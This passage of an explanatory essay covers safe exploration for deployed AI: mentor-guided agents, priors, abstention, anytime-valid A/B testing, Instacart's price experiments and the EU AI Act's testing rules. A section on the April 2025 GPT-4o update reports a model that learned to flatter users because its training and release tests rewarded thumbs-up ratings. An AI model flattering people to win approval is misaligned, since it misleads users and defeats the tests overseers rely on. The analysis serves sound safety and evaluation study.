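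Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which has a weaker aim. It explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking the mentor falls to zero. They tested it in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor or any of three agents with the optimality guarantee, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor's choices, but when it acts on its own it may still misjudge a situation and cause a disaster.

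### Counting the choices that an action destroys

A supporter of value-of-information methods could reply that a proper calculation already accounts for irreversible actions, because it counts the future choices they rule out. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, made this argument in 1974 about decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open while information arrives *quasi-option value*.

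Suppose a customer asks the AI to free up storage. Deleting an old backup is worth 10 points to her if she never needs it again, but costs her 70 points if she does. There is a 10% chance that she will need it, and she will know within a week. Deleting it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 70, or 2 points on average, which is better than never deleting it. If the AI waits a week, it can delete the backup only if she doesn't need it, which is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9 points. The quasi-option value is the difference between deciding with the information and deciding without it:

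9 − 2 = 7 points

The AI should therefore wait unless the delay would lose the customer more than 7 points. A rule such as the knowledge gradient does not account for this, because it assumes that every option will still be available after the trial.

The calculation protects the customer here because it includes her own later choice. If the company counts only its choices for later customers, the calculation includes no such penalty for destroying her backup, because the company can still return to the baseline for everyone else.

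A *Bayes-optimal* agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward under its prior, including what it might learn and what it might lose for good. It may decide to stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action is safe and always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the date never coming. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, and values are scaled so that taking the safe action forever is worth 0.5.

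There is a 25% chance that the date has already arrived, so testing the other action once at the start is worth about 0.59, and the agent should explore. If it tests the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes is then about 99%, and another test is worth at most 0.46. The agent stops testing, even if the date is step 200.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents a general version of this result, due to Laurent Orseau. If the prior covers all computable worlds, there is some world in which a Bayes-optimal agent settles for a policy that is permanently worse than the best one. Because the agent is not guaranteed to ever become optimal, it can avoid pressing the red button, unlike agents that try everything.

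### Priors that leave the danger out

The Bayesian reply works only if the prior includes the danger. The customer-service company's calculations assume that single outcomes vary by about 8 points. A 5,000-point loss is more than 600 standard deviations from any expected outcome, so the possibility of one has practically no influence on the calculation. Until the first loss occurs, good results only make the system more confident. If a procedure harms one customer in 10,000, the first loss could easily take 10,000 customers to appear.

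The system would drop the procedure only after a customer had been harmed. If 48 customers had averaged 11 points and the next one scored −4,990, its estimate would fall from 10.5 to about −66. If that customer never returned to give a score, the system would keep using the procedure.

A prior that gives a danger zero probability is worse still, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that Bayesian methods need a prior that includes the true world, or something close to it, and a system that can calculate the posterior, which is often impractical in a complicated world.

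A prior can also make an agent avoid a danger that doesn't exist. Leike describes a "dogmatic" prior, under which any departure from some chosen policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. An agent with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn even slightly more than zero reward. It never learns that the danger is imaginary, because following the policy gives it no evidence about what would happen if it stopped. Leike proves that such a prior exists for any policy that a computer can carry out. Two Bayes-optimal agents can therefore calculate correctly and still behave very differently, with one exploring recklessly and the other not exploring at all.

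### Abstaining in unfamiliar cases

Liaw and Plaut propose a method that relies on distance instead of a prior. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a boundary around the familiar cases, at a distance equal to the natural logarithm of the number of trials. For 100,000 trials, this is about 11.5.
2. It divides the space inside the boundary into small boxes of similar cases.
3. If a case falls outside the boundary and its surrounding boxes, the system abstains.
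4. If a case falls inside, the system commits, unless earlier results in the same box already show that committing does harm there.

Suppose each case has n features, such as the customer's age or the length of the complaint. Apart from a factor that depends on L and the noise, the expected regret is at most of the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of cases beyond the boundary)

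Both terms grow more slowly than T as long as new cases come from the same distribution. In the earlier example, where a tenth of cases lie beyond distance 10, the system would abstain on about 8,700 of 100,000 cases.

Inside the boundary, the algorithm is less cautious than SafeOpt, which uses only settings it has shown to be safe. This algorithm commits until the evidence shows harm, so in every harmful box some users are harmed before the system stops. The boundary only limits how much each of them can lose, to about L × 11.5 points. That limit is useful only if the company knows L, and it is hard to see how the company could learn how sharply results worsen in unfamiliar cases without trying some.

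The method also needs a harmless way to abstain. A customer-service AI can pass the case to a person or use the baseline, but if a system that monitors patients for heart attacks stays silent, a patient may be harmed.

### Asking a mentor

A *mentor* is a person or trusted system that can act or advise in an unfamiliar case. By asking a mentor, the deployed system can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it on anybody.

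Having a mentor does not guarantee safety if the system can ask for help only rarely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell consider a system in which each trial carries some chance of catastrophe and the mentor's answers are the only feedback. They prove that if the share of trials on which the system asks falls to zero as the number of trials grows, then in the worst case catastrophe becomes almost certain, even with a perfect mentor.

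The proof divides the possible cases into many sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 1,000 sections and two actions, and that the wrong action carries a 1 in 4,000 chance of catastrophe on average. The system can ask 100 questions in 100,000 trials. It learns the safe action in at most 100 sections and has to guess in the other 900, where it is wrong about half the time. It takes the wrong action about 45,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 100,000 trials is about 1 in 77,000.

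The problem becomes solvable under two further assumptions. The mentor must follow some rule from a known set that is not too flexible, so that a limited number of answers reveals the pattern. Advice must also carry over to similar cases. If a doctor says that a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray needs no treatment, for example, the same is probably true of a 3.1-millimetre spot. Plaut and colleagues call this "local generalization". The system then works as follows:

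1. It gives more weight to rules that match the mentor's past answers, and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. It finds the most similar past case in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If even that case is too different, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks on some trials at random, to keep the weights accurate.

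The weights keep the number of wrong actions small, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. As the number of trials grows, the share of trials in which the system asks a question falls to zero. The risk of catastrophe that the system adds to the mentor's own, summed over all trials, also falls to zero.

Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper extends the result to systems whose actions have lasting effects and that also have to perform well. It compares the system with the mentor starting from the same point, so a system that ends up in hell while the mentor reaches heaven gets no credit for making the best of it. The regret and the expected number of questions are both at most of the order of

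T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. Since the standard of comparison is the mentor, the guarantee is worth little if the mentor is careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no reliably safe mentor exists for some application, it may be better not to use AI for it.

Kosoy's method can end up doing better than the mentor. It assumes a limited number of situations, actions and *hypotheses*. Each hypothesis describes how the world might work and how the mentor would behave in it. The mentor must never enter a trap, and must choose the best long-run action with at least some small probability. From time to time, the system picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true. It discards hypotheses that become very improbable, and takes the planned action only if the mentor might take it under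 every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it lets the mentor choose. If the system discards the true hypothesis by bad luck, it may enter a trap.

For a system that plans about 100,000 steps ahead, the main terms in Kosoy's bounds are about 5,600 for regret and 18 for the number of questions. Other factors can make both figures much larger, including one that multiplies them by 1,000 when there are 100 hypotheses.

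### Avoiding what has never happened before

A company may not be able to list every disaster it wants to avoid. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids causing events for the first time, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. The agent collects possible worlds, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β. It then picks the plan whose worst result across those worlds is best.

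For any event E, such as deleting the only copy of someone's photos, there is a possible world that matches the real one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart before E happens. If β is high enough, it therefore keeps considering the disastrous world, where causing E is worth nothing. It chooses a plan that avoids E or, if every plan is worth nothing in the worst case, asks its mentor. The dogmatic prior paralyses an agent in much the same way, but this agent can rule out the disastrous world if its mentor causes E and the rewards continue.

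The agent also asks the mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent would in its own worst case. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking falls to zero. It can also depart from the mentor's habits when it has learned a better option. For example, if the mentor chooses by tossing a coin and heads yields twice the reward of tails, the agent learns to favour heads.

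The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the prior probability of the disastrous world. If w is one in a million, a β of 95% guarantees nothing. To be 95% sure that the agent never causes E first, the company would have to set β at about 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter write w as the prior probability of the true world times a constant that depends on E, so the guarantee becomes empty as the probability given to the true world approaches zero. The designers don't have to describe the danger, but the prior still has to include it.

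Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first helps, because the evidence then raises the probabilities of the true world and its disastrous twin together. Learning from what the mentor does also has an advantage over relying on the mentor to veto bad plans because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, people may not recognise a dangerous series of actions even if they would never take it themselves.

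The guarantee covers only the first loss, so once one customer has lost her photos, it no longer protects the next customer. Cohen and Hutter also give no limit on how many questions the agent asks before it becomes independent, and an agent that takes one-in-a-million worlds seriously will probably ask a great many. The full calculation is impractical except with very simple sets of possible worlds, so Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

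### More features, weaker guarantees

The methods that rely on distance need results or answers from throughout the space of possible cases. If ten reference cases are enough to cover one feature, covering ten features takes 10 billion. The table shows the bounds for 100,000 trials, leaving out constants and logarithms. The regret figures are for Liaw and Plaut's abstaining system, and the last two columns are for the mentor method in Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper.

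| Features | Regret when abstaining | Questions to the mentor | Added risk of catastrophe, summed over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 5,600 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 5,600 | 14,700 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 38,300 | 59,300 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 89,300 | 94,500 | 0.94 |

These are upper bounds, so a real system may do better, but the omitted factors can make the bounds useless. Even with one feature, including the logarithms raises the first regret figure from 2,200 to about 285,000. A system that always abstained would have a regret of at most 100,000, because committing never scores more than 1.

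The share of trials on which the mentor method asks a question falls very slowly as the system runs longer. Halving that share takes 16 times as many trials with one feature and about 4 million times as many with ten. Language models represent a piece of text with thousands of numbers. If each number counted as a feature, the bound would allow the system to ask on practically every trial.

Kosoy's bounds do not depend on the number of features, but they grow with the number of hypotheses, and a realistic description of customers would need many. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the system with existing records so that the mentor does not have to cover the whole space. A customer-service company has plenty of such records because its staff have handled unusual requests for years.

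The company could also use a mentor only for irreversible actions, and describe each case by two or three features, such as the age of the account and the date of the last backup. That would keep the number of questions manageable, but the system would then treat customers with the same features as equally safe. It would not distinguish between two customers with ten-year-old accounts and no backup, even if one had prints of all her photos and the other had no copies.

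## Checking on real users that the limit held

Every guarantee so far depends on the company's assumptions, such as how much scores vary or whether customers will keep behaving as they did before. The company therefore has to use customers' actual outcomes to check whether the limit held. It cannot calculate a customer's loss from their score alone, because it cannot observe how the same customer would have fared on the baseline.

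The company can estimate the average loss by keeping a randomly chosen group of customers on the baseline and comparing their average with that of the other customers. Because the assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance and by the procedure they got.

### Choosing the measures and the comparison group

Before the trial starts, the company should write down which outcomes count as harm. If a new procedure changes nothing and the company checks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that looks real. A team that wants to release the procedure can then report any such difference that looks like an improvement.

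The company also has to decide in advance how to count customers who leave no score. If the new procedure drives away one customer in ten, and those customers would have scored 0 while the rest average 10, the recorded average is 10 but the true average is 9.

The running example has assumed that the baseline always averages 10 points. In practice the average moves with holidays, price changes and the day of the week, so old records are a poor substitute for a group that stays on the baseline during the trial. Even with such a group, a careless comparison can hide a loss. Suppose 10,000 customers arrive each week and the company raises the share on the new procedure from 10% to 50%, just as a holiday lifts everyone's scores by 4 points:

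| Week | Baseline average | New procedure's average | Customers on the new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 5,000 |
| Both weeks pooled | 11.4 | 12.3 | 6,000 |

The new procedure is one point worse in each week but looks 0.9 points better overall, because most of its customers arrived in the good week. The company has to compare the groups within each week and then combine the differences. The same error can arise with any system that changes its shares as it learns, including most of the bandit methods described earlier.

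### How much customers lose before a test can show it

A standard test compares the two averages after a fixed number of customers. To find a true loss of d points, it needs this many customers in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × σ² / d²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss. With σ at 8 points, the results are:

| True loss per customer | Customers needed in each group | Points lost by then |
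|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,019 | about 2,010 |
| 1 | 1,005 | about 1,005 |
| 3 | 112 | about 335 |

Customers thus lose about 1,000 points in total before the test has a four-in-five chance of detecting a loss of 1 point per customer. A loss budget of 500 points, like the one in the release example, would run out about halfway through the test. Customers lose more in total when the loss per customer is smaller, because the number of customers needed to detect it grows faster than the loss per customer shrinks.

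The company can reduce the damage by accepting a slower test. If only 5% of customers get the new procedure, the test needs about 530 customers in that group, which halves the points lost, but it needs about 10,600 customers in total instead of 2,010. The company can also accept more false alarms, because a missed loss hurts customers while a false alarm delays an improvement. It doesn't have to weigh the two errors as scientific journals do. If it accepts a 20% chance of stopping a procedure that is no worse than the baseline, it needs only 363 customers in each group.

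Failing to find harm may not show that the limit held. If two groups of 1,005 customers have the same average score, the 95% interval for the loss still extends to 0.7 points, so the company has not shown that it kept to a cap of 0.5. To show that, the whole interval must be below 0.5. If the two procedures are equally good, the company needs about 4,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of showing this.

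Late results add to the loss. A system as busy as Intercom's Fin handles 2,010 conversations in about ten minutes. If scores came in a day later, the company would have served all 100,000 customers before seeing any scores. With an even split and a true loss of 1 point per customer on the new procedure, it would have lost 50,000 points. The company therefore has to keep the number of customers on the new procedure low while it waits. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) develops tests for experiments in which users enter at different times and some outcomes are still missing. When conditions change, it recommends monitoring until every user has been observed for a period fixed in advance, instead of stopping early to declare a winner.

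### Looking at the results every day

Anyone worried about harm will check the results as they come in, but the standard test's 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single check. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that someone who checks after every result and stops as soon as the test is "significant" is certain to get a false alarm eventually. With 10,000 results, the error rate can already be more than double the stated one. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated checking the data after every ten respondents and found that ordinary tests also gave far too many false alarms.

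Checking the results repeatedly can harm users as well as lead a team to reject good ideas. A team waiting for proof of safety can stop the first time the interval falls below the cap by chance, then release a procedure that exceeds the cap.

Johari and colleagues define an *always-valid* p-value as one that keeps its promise whenever the experimenter decides to stop. If there is no difference, the chance that it is at or below 5% at the moment of stopping is at most 5%, even if the results themselves determined that moment. One way to get such a value is to calculate after each result how much better the data fit a range of possible differences than no difference at all:

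Λ = average over possible differences of (probability of the data with that difference / probability of the data with no difference)

The company stops when Λ reaches 20. The reason this works is easiest to see as a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that the procedures differ, at odds that would be fair if they did not. Λ is what the gambler has left after each result. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the general rule, known as Ville's inequality:

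P(Λ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A test that lets us look at the results at any time needs more customers. Suppose the range of possible differences in Λ has a standard deviation of 1 point. After 1,005 customers in each group, the measured difference has to be about 1.1 points to stop the trial, compared with 0.7 in the standard test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 1 point, we now need about 1,600 customers in each group.

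In return, the trial ends much sooner if the harm is large. With a true loss of 3 points per customer, half of trials stop within about 160 customers, after a total loss of under 500 points. A company that planned for 1,005 customers and did not check the results before the end would have lost about 3,000 points. The always-valid test is therefore better for protecting customers, even though it is slower to find small losses.

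Commercial platforms have used these methods for years. The one described by Johari and colleagues went into service in January 2015 and had thousands of clients. Adobe offers a related method that gives an interval instead of a p-value (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023, *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*). *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applies the idea to canary releases by counting events, where a rise in errors or a fall in successful sign-ins is a sign that the new version is worse. Netflix's system, described in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), also compares whole distributions, so it can catch a release that is much worse for a few users but barely changes the average.

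### Who stops the trial

A stopping rule protects customers only if someone follows it. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) tested stopping rules on about 2,000 experiments at Meta in *Let Them Peek*. Under their design, the company checks the results once a day and calculates the chance that the experiment would pass its usual test at the end. The company releases the change if that chance is high enough and abandons it if the chance is low enough. Experiments took about 8 days on average instead of 14.

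Perini and colleagues warn that experimenters often wait before acting on a signal because they want more data or want other measures to settle. Ignoring a signal to abandon a change breaks the guarantee, since a bad change then gets extra chances to look good. They therefore recommend that an automated agent end the experiment, with exceptions only for data problems the company has defined beforehand.

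That is good advice for stopping, but delaying a release does less damage, and a person who hesitates because something seems wrong may be right. The design also makes its first check on day 5, which suits a company that wants to save time but leaves users exposed to a plainly harmful change for four days. The company would need a separate check for harm from the first day.

Two further corrections matter when the same people use a system repeatedly. A user who is unhappy on Monday is likely to be unhappy on Tuesday, so a second day of data from the same users adds less than a day of new ones. Perini and colleagues replace the number of days t with

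t² / (sum of the correlations between all pairs of days, counting each day with itself)

If the results of any two days had a correlation of 0.3, fourteen days would give only about as much information as three independent ones. A company that ignored this would be far too sure of its results. Stopping early also distorts the estimate. When an experiment ends because the change looks good, the result is probably partly luck, so the company should expect the real benefit to be smaller, or the real loss larger, than the figure recorded on the last day.

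### Harm to a few customers, and harm that comes later

A test of the average effect can miss severe harm to a minority. In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) simulated trials with 2,000 participants and one check halfway through. The treatment harmed a minority and had no effect on everyone else. When the minority was 10% of participants, a common stopping test ended fewer than a fifth of the trials, even when the harm was a full standard deviation. If a treatment helps half of the participants and harms the other half by the same amount, the average effect is zero, and the test is designed to let the trial continue.

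The company can detect harm much faster by checking the group of customers it affects. Suppose the new procedure leaves one customer in ten worse off by 10 points and does not affect the rest. The average loss is 1 point, which takes about 1,005 customers on each procedure to detect. If the company looks only at affected customers, it needs about ten on each procedure, and the first 100 or so customers on each will include that many. Checking 20 such groups requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, but about 200 customers on each procedure would still be enough.

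That works if the company has thought of the group that is harmed. Adam and colleagues offer a method for when it has not. At each check, a machine-learning model uses other participants' results to estimate how likely each person is to be harmed, and the stopping test gives more weight to those who probably are. With enough data, this method stops a harmful trial more often than the ordinary test does, and it rarely stops a harmless one. It requires the participants' recorded characteristics to be related to the harm. Adam and colleagues also do not settle what the company should do after stopping. It could withdraw the procedure only from the affected group and keep it for those it helps.

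Some harm appears only after the trial has ended, as when a customer looks for her deleted photos a year later, so even a clean record over 30,000 trials cannot rule it out. The company should therefore keep following both groups after the trial. It should also keep some customers on the baseline after a full release, because otherwise it would have nothing to compare the new procedure with. But if the new procedure averages 12 points, 2 more than the baseline, 5,000 customers left on the baseline miss out on 10,000 points in total, so the company should end the comparison once late harm has become unlikely.

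Customers can also affect one another. Suppose the new procedure passes more problems to human staff, and everyone then waits longer. The baseline group's score falls from 10 points to 9, and the new group scores 8.5. The measured loss is 0.5 points, which is within the cap, but customers on the new procedure have actually lost 1.5 points and those in the baseline group have lost 1. To detect this, the company has to assign whole regions or days to one procedure, which leaves it with far fewer independent units to compare.

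Limiting the loss from each experiment does not limit a customer's total loss across experiments. If a company runs 20 experiments at once and each is allowed to lower a customer's outcome by 0.5 points, a customer who is in all of them can lose 10 points, which is all that the baseline provides, without any team breaking its limit. The remedy is to track each customer's total loss and stop assigning that customer to new trials when the total reaches a set limit.

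### A ChatGPT update that passed its live test

OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a live test can fail even if the statistics are sound. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

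The A/B test also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the company was checking the model partly against what it had just trained the model to get. A model that has learned to please people will do well on a measure of whether they are pleased, and a larger test would only have made the good result look more certain.

OpenAI's published rules for how models should behave already discouraged flattery, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But none of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured flattery. OpenAI therefore had to weigh its expert testers' doubts against good test results, and it gave more weight to the results.

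Harm is harder to detect when it appears after the conversation ends. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the withdrawal, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In a passage from that statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy being told that an angry message to a relative is justified, rate the answer highly and regret sending the message a week later. A test that collects ratings at the end of the conversation cannot record that regret.

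OpenAI could have caught this problem without waiting for regrets by having reviewers compare a random sample of replies from the old and new versions and count how often each flattered the user. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery, and it promised to block a release over doubts about a model's behaviour even when the A/B results are good. It also said it might let volunteers try some models first.

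A company can fix its measures in advance and still promise to act on doubts. Fixing the measures is meant to keep the company from searching for favorable results, so it should restrict only the evidence the company may use to call a version safe. The company should remain free to stop for any reason.

### Instacart's price tests

In the ChatGPT case the company did not know that users were worse off, but a company running price tests can easily see how much a shopper loses, because the loss is the extra amount the shopper pays. Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, bought an AI pricing tool called Eversight in 2022 and let retailers use it to test different prices on different shoppers.

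Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports an investigation with two partner organisations. Volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their Instacart baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied data complete enough to use. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and for those items the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest. Basket totals varied by about 7%. At one Seattle store, 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total, \$114.34, while others saw up to \$123.93.

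The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices and shoppers' age, race, sex, income or past use of Instacart. This fits the company's statement that it assigned prices at random. Instacart also told the researchers that only ten retailers were taking part, that most customers saw the standard price and that some paid less.

How much a shopper lost depends on the price used for comparison. The report estimates that the price differences could cost a household of four about \$1,200 a year, which is 7% of Instacart's figure for yearly grocery spending. That estimate uses the gap between expensive and cheap baskets, so it overstates the loss relative to the standard price. It also assumes that the same family gets the expensive basket every week. If Instacart randomly assigned each family to a new group for every order, the higher and lower prices would largely cancel out over a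 year. The researchers found that shoppers fell into a few groups with identical prices for the whole basket, but tests lasting an hour cannot show whether people stayed in the same group.

A cap on the average loss would not have protected the shoppers who saw higher prices, because the lower prices others saw would have offset them in the average. The later benefit is also less clear than in the customer-service example, where a test that leaves some customers a point worse off helps the company serve others better. Instacart advertised that Eversight could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each sale by 2% to 5%. It told the researchers that the tests helped retailers keep essential items affordable. Both claims may be true, but a retailer that learns which prices shoppers do not notice can also use this to charge later shoppers more.

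Shoppers had no chance to object because, as Instacart said on its website, they "are not aware that they're in an experiment." Instacart also called the price changes negligible there. In December 2025 it ended all such tests and acknowledged that they had left some people questioning the prices they saw. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already opened an investigation into the tool, according to a Reuters report cited in The Packer's *Instacart Ends AI-driven Price Experiments After Criticism*.

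In October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to explain how they set prices. James (2026) notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that this is a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law. In August the FTC had proposed a policy under which using personal data to set prices without telling customers or getting their consent may be illegal (Willkie, 2026). Purely random tests use no personal data, so it is not clear that this part of the policy would cover them.

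### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law does require consent for some tests of AI on the public. The rules are in Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026. They cover *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess people's credit or prioritise emergency calls, when a developer tries them out in real conditions before putting them on the market. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets these conditions among others:

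- The developer must submit a test plan to the national authority and get its approval. In most cases, no answer within 30 days counts as approval.
- The test may last at most six months, with one possible extension of another six.
- Participants must give informed consent beforehand. They must learn the purpose of the test, its expected duration and any inconvenience it may cause them.
- They may leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and may ask the developer to delete their data.
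- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's decisions effectively, and participants must learn how to request this.
- After a serious incident, the developer must act immediately to reduce the harm or else suspend the test. It is liable for any damage under the ordinary law.

Police tests may go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not have any negative effect on the people involved.

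The amending regulation, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), left Article 61 unchanged. It extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests of AI in cars, aircraft and trains. It requires national rules for those tests to include most of the conditions in Article 60, such as consent, but omits the requirement that decisions be reversible. The omission is understandable, since a car's decision not to brake can't be reversed, but it removes the protection where a mistake is most likely to be permanent. The extended rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

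These articles would not protect the customers in the running example, because customer service is not on the list of high-risk uses and the rules cover temporary tests before release, while the company's system learns in service. The law on personal data still applies to such a system. The two articles also set no numerical limit on how much worse off a participant may be. They rely on consent and reversibility, so a test could meet both requirements and still exceed any cap described here.

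### Experimenting without telling anyone

The objection to secret experiments is partly about harm and partly about who decides. The first 1,000 customers in the running example lose an expected point each for the benefit of others, and the company, which also gains from the result, makes that choice for them. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Instacart Ended All Item Price Tests*, Senator Chuck Schumer objected to more than the money when he called quietly charging shoppers different prices "creepy, costly, and unfair".

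Defenders of A/B tests reply, with good reason, that companies change their products all the time, and that a change without a test is an experiment on everybody with no comparison group. If the company switched all 100,000 customers to a new procedure that averages 7 points, they would lose 300,000 points, or 3 each, and most people wouldn't call it an experiment. An always-valid test would usually end after a loss of about 500 points, so it would be odd to require consent for the test but not for the switch.

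However, this reply works only if the company would otherwise release the change to everyone. It does not cover a trial of something the company expects to be worse, because without the trial the company would leave customers on the baseline. When Intercom slowed down its AI to study the effect of delay, no customer would have had slower answers without the test. The same is true of the new procedure with an estimated average of 9. Deliberate exploration therefore needs a better justification than an ordinary A/B test, and the most obvious one is the agreement of the people who bear the loss.

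A company that finds it impractical to ask every customer can ask fewer, because the standard test for a loss of 1 point takes 2,010 customers, about 2% of the 100,000. The test could go ahead even if almost all of the 100,000 refused. Companies may also object that people behave differently when they know about a test, and shoppers who knew about a price test would certainly compare prices. Volunteers may respond differently from other customers too, and the company would still have to watch for harm when it released the procedure more widely.

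If a test costs users money and telling them beforehand would spoil it, the company can tell them afterwards and pay them back. A grocery service, for example, knows what each shopper paid and what the standard price was, so it could refund the difference, though this would reduce its profit from the test.
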